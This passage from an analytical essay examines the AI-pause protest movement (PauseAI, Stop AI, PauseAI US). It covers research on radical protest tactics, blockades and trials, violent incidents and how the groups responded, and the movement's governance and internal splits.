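The other group's radical aims made no clear difference to support for the moderate group. Its radical tactics raised that support from 4.90 to 5.32 when its aims were moderate, but only from 5.12 to 5.17 when its aims were radical. The difference between those gains could be due to chance. If it is real, PauseAI would probably gain little from Stop AI's radical tactics, because Stop AI also makes a radical demand, a permanent ban.

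The experiments may also make the theory look stronger than it is. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge encourages comparison. Everyone read about two groups, so the results can't show whether the moderates would have done better alone. Participants also never heard anyone claim that the two groups were secretly the same people, as a hostile politician might.

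### What a motorway protest did for Friends of the Earth

In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign, Just Stop Oil's week of protests on the M25 in November 2022.

The research group Social Change Lab had learned the protest dates in advance and commissioned the pollster YouGov to survey 1,741 British adults just before the protests. Afterward, 1,415 of those adults answered again. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% between the two surveys, according to Social Change Lab's own write-up, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*.

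That rise alone is weak evidence, because the COP27 climate summit was in the news during the same fortnight. Better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to show the largest increases in support for Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with an extra 0.09 points of support. But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so even if the link is entirely causal, it accounts for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support. The other two-thirds would have to come from the summit or something else.

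The link may not be causal. Someone who followed the climate news closely that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons. Social Change Lab replies that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policies, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for them. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, though that could be chance.

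This reply weakens one objection but raises another. Friends of the Earth cares more about getting climate policies passed than about gaining supporters. A blockade could likewise bring PauseAI more supporters without making the treaty it wants more popular.

### Evidence that extreme protest backfires

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its activists blocked highways or vandalized property. They tended to see such acts as immoral and felt less connected to the activists, and so identified with them less. The same acts can also raise awareness and pressure institutions, which creates the dilemma in the title.

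Two of these three researchers also worked on the 2022 experiments. The findings are compatible because people in the earlier experiments judged a movement by its own extreme acts, while people in the later ones judged a peaceful group after reading about another group's extreme acts.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a French experiment with 8,001 people that is harder to reconcile with the idea that moderates benefit. The experiment tested the effects of reading about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies. A more moderate climate group did not benefit from the more extreme actions.

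In smaller studies, Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain about protests ranging from a rally with placards to blockades and spray paint. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme tactics hurt the activists' own image, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement.

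Extreme tactics therefore seem likely to make radicals less popular. Moderates may gain a little or nothing, and the effect on the cause could be anything from neutral to harmful. A moderate group has little reason to encourage a blockade to improve its own image, or to panic when somebody else organizes one.

Even these modest conclusions may not apply to AI groups. In the second survey, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been a household name for decades. Few people know PauseAI or Stop AI, and the two names are easy to confuse. Social Change Lab itself suspected that contrast works best in large movements where people can easily tell the factions apart.

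The AI groups also appear at one another's events. In March 2026 Holly Elmore of PauseAI US spoke at a Stop the AI Race rally that Stop AI joined. David Krueger of Evitable spoke at a Stop AI press conference and urged nonviolent direct action. Appearing together makes sense for groups that draw crowds of a few dozen, but it makes people more likely to associate the groups with one another and less likely to contrast them.

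### A locked door and a jury

In Stop AI's best-documented blockade, on 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police offered to let them continue a few feet away, on the public sidewalk. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

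The protesters could have held up the same signs on the sidewalk without risking a criminal record, so blocking the doors was a credible sign of their commitment. But doing so also made it easy for prosecutors to talk about the doors and public safety instead of superintelligence.

One defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. She wanted to use the necessity defense, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, a defendant who uses it has to show, among other things, that there was an emergency and that she had no adequate legal alternative. The second point is hard to argue when PauseAI US is lobbying Congress and holding lawful marches against AI development. Kaufmyn could have replied that none of this had slowed the AI companies down.

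Stop AI hoped to make Sam Altman testify about the danger of AI. In November 2025, an investigator for the defense walked on stage during a public interview with Altman and served him a subpoena. A judge quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

In June 2026, the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. An Israeli news report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), says the jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. The Greenpeace activists at Lyng could at least argue that they were protecting neighboring fields, but a chain that police can cut within hours does much less to prevent the harm AI protesters fear.

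The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, minus time served, which left about a week, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Before the trial, she had guessed that she would get about 30 days. She seems to have been the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. Several outlets called her the first person jailed for it, but Guido Reichstadter had been booked into the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI.

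The punishment got far more attention than the trial. About 20 members attended Stop AI's press conference on the trial's first day, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that answered the emailed invitation. In August, journalists in several countries covered the jailing of Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher. Holdo (2026) reports in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* that the MIT professor Max Tegmark complained that she was going to jail while AI chiefs who admit their products may cause extinction were not. Holdo, who wrote a book defending disruptive protest, adds that many people think Kaufmyn did what every citizen should be doing.

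Some of the attention went to a more moderate group. The American news broadcast *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, from Democracy Now!, opened with a short recording of Kaufmyn speaking from jail, followed by a much longer interview with Connor Leahy of ControlAI. Leahy explained the case against superintelligence and told viewers to contact their lawmakers. He might have appeared anyway, since he had recently testified to Congress. But the sequence suggests that radicals can help moderates by making news that moderates are then invited to discuss, a benefit that experiments on attitudes don't measure.

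Kaufmyn's message from jail was less focused. She mentioned extinction, but also Gaza, surveillance, fascism, jobs, suicides and mass shootings. Leahy explained ControlAI's demand, which is to make creating superintelligence a crime, more clearly than Kaufmyn explained Stop AI's.

Some 13 students used similar tactics in August 2026, when they occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before their arrest, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The French experiment included an office occupation, which was less extreme than blocking public transport.

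### Thirty days without food

A hunger strike can show the same commitment as a blockade without inconveniencing anyone else. Reichstadter began one on 1 September 2025 outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the risk AI poses to human existence and call for an end to its development. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

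Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes, and stopped when, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Morgan (2026), who profiled the movement, writes that several news outlets covered the strikes but neither company responded.

The strikers avoided the usual backlash against extreme protest, because people object mainly to acts that harm or disrupt others, but they had little leverage. A hunger strike puts pressure on someone who would feel, or look, responsible if the striker died. Prison authorities are often in that position because they have custody of the striker. Anthropic was not responsible in that way for a man on the sidewalk, and giving in to him would have encouraged others to try the same thing.

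Reichstadter was clearly sincere, but his sincerity is weak evidence of how many other people are worried. He had also gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in 2022 and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the loss of abortion rights. A politician who knew this might conclude that he makes great sacrifices for many causes and discount his protest, as she might discount the familiar faces at a march. She would learn more from a sacrifice by someone like Trazzi, a former AI researcher, because he has some knowledge of what he is protesting about.

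Trazzi later organized the Stop the AI Race rally of March 2026. The strike had not persuaded DeepMind, but it may have helped him become known among people who would attend a protest.

### How Stop AI dealt with its cofounder

Sam Kirchner, who co-founded Stop AI with Reichstadter, often said in public that he was committed to nonviolence. At a planning meeting in November 2025, he quarreled with other members about the wording for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, had been broadening its message beyond extinction, and Kirchner reportedly objected.

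Kirchner's former colleagues allege that he later demanded access to the group's money and hit Hall several times in the head when Hall refused. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me." According to Stop AI, Kirchner accepted responsibility the same day and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done.

Stop AI expelled Kirchner, blocked his access to its funds and told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety. On the morning of 21 November, members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty, and they alerted security staff at the big AI companies. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside. According to WIRED, the company's internal message said Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to staff. According to Goldman, callers told police that day that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices.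 Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat.

Nobody was hurt at OpenAI. Kirchner was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, so no court had heard his account. At the press conference before her first hearing, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch.

Stop AI's warning was more convincing than most condemnations of violence because the group damaged its own reputation by saying publicly that its cofounder might be dangerous, and did so before anyone outside had forced it to. Its statement was clumsier than its actions. It ended with the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety.

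PauseAI US stressed in response that it had never worked with Stop AI. It also disclosed that it had organized a protest with Kirchner in February 2024, when he was campaigning under the name No AGI. The disclosure was sensible because a reporter who found out later could have presented the protest as a secret.

### The attack on Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he threw the bomb, then struck the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured.

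The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that officers allegedly found a document on the suspect that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened the CEO, Sam Altman. California prosecutors charged the suspect with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. He also faces federal charges over an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

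He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to Newsday (2026). His lawyer, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). In June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, in case she was an accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) presents this as a line of inquiry, and the call could have an innocent explanation.

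On 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not seeking this at the time. They said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

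His links to the protest groups were slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* says he joined its public chat server about two years earlier, held no role and attended no events. None of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. In December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Before April, most readers would have taken that as a call to join a march.

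He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it firmly answered yes, and that he then stopped using the forum, several months before the attack.

### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blames the movement's rhetoric. She told Goldman that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent should not be surprised when someone takes extreme action. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but argues that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radicalized without anyone urging them to attack, and that the lockdown of November 2025 was a warning.

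Some people in the movement share part of this worry. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly asked campaigners to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Friends said Kirchner had been consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. Hall thought fear was also a poor way to recruit, because people who get too scared "just kind of shut down."

A few campaigners have gone further than predicting disaster. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Clips had surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race would be to walk to the labs and "burn them down". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Sherman regretted the wording and said he had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

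PauseAI replies that frightened people will look for something to do whether or not a movement exists. Without organized, peaceful groups, it argues, some would be isolated and desperate, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organizing even more important.

Both sides could be right. Warnings of extinction might push a few people toward violence while organized groups dissuade others. Whether the movement makes violence more likely overall depends on which effect is larger, and one or two cases aren't enough to tell. If a message drove one listener in a million to violence, almost everyone who heard it would still be peaceful, so it could seem harmless to someone who had met only those listeners.

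The Altman case doesn't fit either argument well. If the allegations are true, the accused knew about two nonviolent groups, had been on PauseAI's server for two years and still took no part in a campaign, so the alternative PauseAI offered wasn't enough for him. But the little he wrote there doesn't show that he got his fear from PauseAI. He could have got it from a bestselling book, from Altman himself, who once described the worst case as "lights out for all of us," or from the heads of AI companies who signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

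If the defense is right about psychosis, the case is even weaker evidence of how campaigners' words affect people in general, though those words might still have shaped the defendant's choice of target.

Transformer cites the climate movement as a counterexample, because decades of warnings about a threat to civilization have not led to the violence against oil executives that Weiss-Blatt's theory might predict. This is reasonable evidence that dire warnings can coexist with peaceful protest. But most climate campaigners talk about damage that builds up over decades, whereas some AI campaigners say that everyone could die within a few years, which leaves frightened people less time to wait for petitions to work.

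Anger at AI companies also extends well beyond people who fear extinction. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) points to widespread resentment over jobs and the environment. That resentment would remain even if campaigners stopped mentioning extinction. AI safety advocates quickly condemned the attack, while Instagram and Reddit users with no evident ties to the movement made jokes and asked how to pay the suspect's bail.

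Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, distinguishes groups that want to destroy technology by force from groups that want to regulate or pause it. He told Goldman that people easily confuse the two. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of protest groups, and he recommends engaging with these groups, because the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints.

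Lubrano's distinction sorts groups well. It places PauseAI and Stop AI on the same side because neither wants to hurt anyone, even though only one obeys the law. But it does not fully address Weiss-Blatt's worry about individuals on the fringes of peaceful groups. A firmly peaceful group may still need to consider how its most frightened readers will interpret its posts.

### Rules against violence

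The groups have tried several ways of preventing violence, or at least of keeping it from being linked to them.

| Safeguard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moderating online forums | PauseAI's warning over an ambiguous message; Stop AI's threat of a ban | A person can stop posting without changing his mind |
| Vetting and signed agreements | PauseAI US volunteers promise to be nonviolent and obey the law | Covers volunteers, not everyone who reads the group's posts |
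| Rules for demonstrations | PauseAI US turns away signs that could suggest violence, even by showing blood | Affects only what happens at the event |
| Expulsion and warnings | Stop AI's expulsion of Kirchner and its alerts to police and companies | The person loses contact with people who might restrain him |
| Public disavowal | Both groups' statements after the attack on Altman's home | Costs little, so it proves little |

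PauseAI US has the strictest rules. It holds protests in consultation with the authorities and assigns a volunteer to make sure nobody blocks the sidewalk. It bans exaggerated language that someone could take as a threat. These rules make it harder for opponents to find a photograph that ties the group to violence, which matters if association with violence is the main danger to moderates. They would not stop a determined attacker, who doesn't need to attend a demonstration.

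Moderation works best on people who don't yet know where the limits are. When the accused asked Stop AI about violence, the group gave the right answer for a forum member, but lost track of him as a result. A moderator who asked why he wanted to know might have learned something worth reporting. The same question might only have annoyed a harmless teenager or a curious journalist, and volunteers are poorly placed to tell these people apart.

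Because PauseAI worked in public, its connection to the accused was easy to find, but outsiders could also check how slight it was. The group nearly lost this advantage when a moderator, following standard procedure after banning him, began deleting his messages. The deletions stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need the messages. A group that expects scrutiny should save a banned member's messages before removing them from view.

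Expulsion poses the hardest problem. Elmore pushed Kirchner out of PauseAI because Kirchner wanted to break the law, and Stop AI later expelled him for allegedly hitting a colleague. Both decisions were defensible, and keeping him in Stop AI would have been unfair to the colleague. But PauseAI itself argues that the most dangerous person is one who is frightened and alone, and after the second expulsion Kirchner belonged to neither group.

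Stop AI has since tried to catch such crises earlier. Members of Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring the group in what they call "regenerative culture", which means looking after one another so that fear and exhaustion don't build up unnoticed. Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a vigil at City Hall, where members prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of AI company employees.

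## Who decides: federations, consensus and splits

PauseAI could stop Sam Kirchner from breaking the law in its name, but not from founding Stop AI. An employer can threaten to fire people and a state can threaten to jail them, whereas a volunteer who dislikes a decision can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a disappointing organization, leaving it (exit) and trying to change it (voice). Exit from a protest group is easy, so the group's decisions bind only those who want to stay.

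People may stay in a group to keep using its name, money and mailing lists, or to be with friends. Members are also more likely to put up with a decision they opposed if they think the right people made it in the right way.

### Leaders nobody chose

Some movements try to avoid the problem by having no leaders. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), Jo Freeman argued that this can't be done. She was writing about the American women's liberation movement, whose small discussion groups had rejected formal structure as oppressive.

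Freeman wrote that any group that lasts develops a structure, whether it wants one or not. A few members who are friends talk between meetings and arrive already agreeing, so they soon have more influence than everyone else without conspiring to get it. Newcomers don't know whose approval they need, and people with full-time jobs don't have time to become friends with the influential members. The group can't dismiss these leaders because it never appointed them.

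Freeman thought leaderless groups also lose control of who speaks for them. Journalists want a spokesperson and will pick one themselves if the movement won't. Other members resent these "stars" and attack them. A star who tires of the attacks either quits or stops feeling responsible to the movement, which then loses whatever influence it had over her.

She accepted that unstructured groups can work if they are small, have one narrow task, talk constantly and don't depend on any single person's skills. Her limit was about five people, or perhaps 15 in overlapping subgroups. Size matters partly because five people form only 10 pairs who need to keep in touch, while 15 form 105. In larger groups, she wanted members to choose people for specific jobs, hold them to account, rotate the jobs and share information widely.

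Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974) that small leaderless groups were a deliberate strategy, which Freeman had misrepresented. Neither essay reports how many groups of each kind succeeded. But Freeman's argument requires only that members of structured groups have some way to challenge cliques, not that these groups have no cliques.

### The Clamshell Alliance and the legal rally

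The Clamshell Alliance tried to organize without formal leaders on a much larger scale. Activists founded it in 1976 to stop construction of a nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The historian Barbara Epstein tells its story in *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991).

People who wanted to occupy the site joined affinity groups of about 10 to 20, which trained together in nonviolence and looked after their own members. Each group sent a "spoke" to larger meetings to report its view and bring proposals back. Decisions required consensus, so members talked until nobody objected strongly enough to block the proposal. Someone with milder doubts could stand aside.

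On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 people occupied the site. Police arrested 1,414 of them, and the state held many for up to two weeks in National Guard armories. Most refused to pay bail, which made detaining them expensive and kept them in the news. The affinity groups kept meeting in the armories. Consensus suited this kind of action because people who had agreed to the plan themselves had more reason to stick to it when it became unpleasant.

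Consensus works less well as numbers grow. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of blocking a proposal, independently of the others. The chance of agreement then follows the same formula as the chance of keeping a secret. A group of 15 has an 86% chance of reaching agreement, while a group of 1,414 has less than one chance in a million. Real members persuade each other and often stand aside, so the true odds are much better. Affinity groups save time, since only their spokespeople have to meet. But they don't reduce the number of people who can stop a decision if every group can block it on behalf of one unhappy member.

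The alliance planned another occupation for June 1978. Its members were already arguing about whether cutting the fence would count as violence. Then the state's attorney general, Thomas Rath, offered them a legal rally on the site if they would leave afterward. Many local residents, whose help the occupiers needed, wanted to accept. With the date approaching, a few leaders accepted without the affinity groups' agreement.

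As many as 20,000 people came, around ten times the number who had occupied the site the year before. Despite the turnout, many members felt betrayed. Some organized as Clams for Democracy, and supporters of more forceful action later formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. When the coalition tried to occupy the site in October 1979, police drove it back. One of the two planned reactors began commercial operation in 1990.

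Epstein's explanation is close to Freeman's. The founders had always led informally, but because the alliance was uncomfortable with having leaders, it had never given them the authority to make an urgent decision. In "Ideology and the Clamshell Identity" (1986), the anthropologist Gary Downey puts more weight on what members believed. They opposed nuclear power partly because they thought it concentrated power in a few hands, so equality within the alliance was part of the cause. On this view, leaders who bypassed the affinity groups were behaving like the people they were fighting.

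Rath's offer also showed how an opponent can exploit a slow procedure. His short deadline meant the alliance had to either lose the offer or break its own rules. If members had agreed in advance who could answer for them in an emergency, they might have avoided the charge of betrayal. They might still have split, because they also disagreed about the fence.

### How PauseAI's federation works

Specific people are now accountable for PauseAI. Until late 2025, a leadership team of around twenty set its direction, and different members attended each meeting. Then Maxime Fournes, who had run the French chapter, became chief executive, as PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* announced. He leads a small executive team that reports to a board, which includes the founder, Joep Meindertsma. Senior volunteers and chapter leads can give their views through an advisory council.

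Outside this center, groups have a good deal of freedom, on terms set out in a charter dated 26 March (PauseAI Global, 2026). A local group can be quite informal, but it needs approval from its country's chapter lead or the organizing director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. A chapter must show that it can sustain campaigns and keep a core team together. It gets more support in return, but also carries more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

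Every chapter adopts the same founding documents, which cover values, mission, public positions, messaging and conduct. Chapters can add to these documents but not contradict them. The table shows the purpose of each part of the system and PauseAI's progress on it by mid-2026.

| Part | What it is meant to prevent | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding documents | Chapters drifting toward other causes | In use |
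| Code of conduct | Abuse, and confusion about who is a member | In use |
| Brand license that the center can revoke | A chapter misusing the PauseAI name | In use |
| Central control of web domains and social media accounts | A departing chapter taking its audience with it | Unfinished |
| Press requests passed upward | Chapters contradicting each other in public | In use |
| Small executive team | Slow decisions that nobody clearly owns | In place |
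| Written records in a shared workspace | Decisions disappearing into chat threads | In use, but the system for logging outside contacts was unfinished |

The center's strongest sanction is revoking a chapter's license, but the unfinished work on domains and accounts weakened that sanction. According to PauseAI's *National Groups*, national groups typically have their own website, social media accounts and legal entity. A chapter that lost its license in mid-2026 might therefore have had to change its name but kept most of its followers. The center can't rely on money for leverage either. It offers small grants, but a director of PauseAI Australia said the chapter's volunteers would carry on even if the global organization ran out of funds.

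The press rule addresses Freeman's problem of stars. Local groups send regional media requests to their national team, which passes important ones to the global communications director, so journalists hear from someone the organization has chosen. One supporter recommended making these lines of authority obvious to outsiders too. He had heard that during the civil rights movement, politicians knew which leaders to call to find out what would satisfy the protesters. PauseAI's German chapter already has one main contact for policymakers.

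Local groups choose how to make their own decisions. In its guide for organizers, PauseAI advises them to settle in advance whether a decision needs unanimity, a majority or just the facilitator's judgment. Any of these would meet Freeman's demand for explicit rules. She also wanted members to choose the people in authority and have the final say over what they did, and the central organization goes less far toward meeting those demands. An advisory council can advise against a decision but not reverse it.

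In exchange, PauseAI could respond to an offer like Rath's within a day. Its volunteers may accept such a decision more readily than the Clamshell's did, since they joined an organization that openly has executives. That won't be tested until the executives accept something many volunteers hate.

### The split that produced Stop AI

PauseAI's ban on illegal action has driven some people out, including Stop AI's two founders. Stop AI had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start, according to *You can't trust violence*, so the disagreement was over whether to obey the law.

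The rule kept PauseAI lawful but did not keep everyone together. PauseAI lost two unusually committed campaigners and any say over what they did next, which mattered when Stop AI later had to expel Kirchner. Had the two men stayed, they would probably have kept pressing for blockades, and the group could have spent years arguing about them, as the Clamshell did about fences. After the split, people who wanted to block a door could do so without first persuading people who didn't.

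It also helped that the founders of Stop AI chose a different name. Reporters often mention the two groups together, but the separate names let them specify which one chained OpenAI's doors.

### One name, two organizations

PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organizations, although their names don't make this clear. PauseAI lists PauseAI US as a California nonprofit registered in January 2024, more than two years before the federation's charter. But the AI newsletter Transformer described it in 2025 as one of PauseAI's local groups. Both organizations call their conferences PauseCon. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) is an admiring account of the American one, which included a lobbying workshop, meetings with congressional offices and a protest at the Capitol. PauseAI held its own in Brussels that year.

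Holly Elmore's social media posts caused most of the trouble. She has written that it is wrong to work for AI companies, to defend them or to have friends with a stake in them, and that her posts represent the worldview of PauseAI US. Dave Kasten, who works in AI safety, says she repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present, and compared him to a supporter of slavery. He asked both organizations to object and says they refused. He also accused PauseAI of playing down how closely the two organizations had worked together at the beginning. Matilda da Rui replied that the history wasn't central to an already long funding appeal, and that including it would have made the confusion worse.

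Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive emailed supporters to say that the organization no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. A post on the forum LessWrong, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, drew a long argument about whether this was right. The email condemned attacks on people's character, as opposed to criticism of their actions, and called them incompatible with nonviolence. This matches PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, which asks members to criticize ideas instead of people and to assume good faith. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* makes a similar case for winning people over.

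Several commenters thought the break was overdue. One had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed it approved of Elmore's approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organization's name, though he didn't endorse every reason in the email.

Elmore's defenders argue that if AI companies are risking everyone's life, people who knowingly help them are doing something terrible, and a movement too polite to say so will look as if it doesn't believe its own warnings. Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show *Doom Debates*, thinks she sometimes judges people without explaining her reasons well enough, but credits her with making it easier for others to speak bluntly. A PauseAI US employee agreed with Elmore that joining an AI company is wrong, and said the organization's top priority was getting volunteers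 to meet congressional staff in their home districts.

In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore describes spending a decade as a leader in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to AI safety. She says campaigning for a pause forced her to quit her job and eventually give up a community she loved.

Some people who disliked her posts still thought PauseAI had given a bad reason for the break. A campaign against AI companies may need to say that a particular executive can't be trusted, which is a judgment of character. One commenter suggested a workable compromise in which organizations would stick to what people have verifiably done and leave judgments of character to individuals. PauseAI could have objected to unfair attacks without ruling out fair ones.

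Another objection to Elmore's style is that safety researchers inside the companies may be less willing to give her evidence she could show politicians, because she has cited the Nuremberg trials as a precedent for prosecuting AI developers. Her defenders answered that a trial is how a civilized society avoids violence, and that people who endanger everyone should expect one.

None of the federation's tools could settle the dispute, because they work only on groups that have accepted them. PauseAI could withdraw its approval, but Elmore went on running an organization with "PauseAI" in its name. A newcomer who never saw the email would have no reason to think anything had changed. PauseAI also said it looked forward to building more with supporters in the United States, so the two organizations could compete for the same volunteers there.

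A new name would solve more of the problem than another disclaimer. One commenter objected that if PauseAI gave up the name, it would be rewarding the behavior it had condemned. Another proposed that a funder persuade Elmore to hand over the name and start a more combative group of her own. Her group would then be like Stop AI, which can be as confrontational as it likes and is responsible for its own conduct.

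### Could someone else take over the movement?

Even if a movement controls its own name, more skilled political actors, including AI companies, could use the public support it creates for their own ends. One commenter on PauseAI's strategy cited the Interstate Commerce Commission as a precedent. Congress created the commission in 1887 after public anger at the railroads, and the railroads may have ended up using it to suppress competition. Historians disagree about this case. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads had wanted federal regulation, while Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that regulators later starved them of revenue.

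PauseAI's director in Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction risk than about other grievances with AI. He says the chapter always brings its message to politicians back to extinction. But a rival leader could appeal to these members by proposing a law on data centers or jobs that did not address the race to superintelligence.

Da Rui accepts that co-optation is a real threat, but she argues that it mainly endangers loose groups of people who share a mood, and that PauseAI is building something more organized. She wants a demand precise enough for supporters to notice if somebody weakens it, and policy experts who check proposed treaties for loopholes in advance. She also relies on members expecting companies to try to win them over, the center and the chapters sharing power, and the movement staying out of party politics.

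An example from the federation supports her. An Australian volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment that would consider a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. At a meeting of national chapters, a representative who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could use such guidelines to look responsible, and gave examples of greenwashing. A small group of Australians might have missed that risk. But the volunteer made the proposal in good faith, and a company trying to mislead campaigners would presumably hide its intentions.

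Other commenters questioned whether the objection was a reason to do nothing, since public concern about AI is growing anyway and someone with other aims will probably organize it if PauseAI doesn't. One added that even rules written by the companies might slow the race by leaving fewer competitors in it. The objector replied that such rules could also entrench the companies and make good regulation harder to win later, but he still supported campaigning for a halt.

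PauseAI's safeguards protect the organization better than they protect the wider public support it hopes to create. The center could revoke the license of a chapter that endorsed a weak bill. But if a senator cited a PauseAI rally as proof that voters wanted the same bill, the center could only contradict him and hope that the marchers heard the correction.

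## One demand or many

If everyone at a PauseAI rally asks for the same thing, the organizers can more easily contradict a senator who cites the rally in support of a weak bill. A single demand is also easy to remember and harder for reporters to get wrong, and it lets anyone check whether the group has won.

In its invitation to the London march of February 2026, PauseAI asked the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle, meaning a pause that all the others would join and independent auditors would monitor. It counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter already, but not yet the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. One marcher thought Hassabis had only said "I think so" and wanted a firmer commitment (*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. PauseAI's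 demand makes it easy to see that this statement doesn't include a promise to stop if the others do.

Just Stop Oil had a similar advantage. It began in 2022 by demanding that the British government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. The Labour Party adopted this policy, won the 2024 election and confirmed it in office. Just Stop Oil then demanded a treaty to end fossil fuel use by 2030, and in 2025 it announced that it would end its street protests, saying it had won its original demand. Labour may have had other reasons for the policy, but the group could tell when the government had agreed.

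Some movements have done well without a realistic demand. Occupy Wall Street refused to make specific demands in 2011 and still got Americans talking about inequality. Extinction Rebellion wanted Britain to reach net zero emissions by 2025, which was close to impossible. In June 2019, two months after the group blocked roads in central London, Parliament set a target of 2050. Supporters of such movements can see that people are paying attention, but they have trouble judging whether a concession is a victory or an attempt to placate them.

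In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics who study protest ranked infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. However, Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?* lists a clear, consistent message among the factors supported by only limited evidence.

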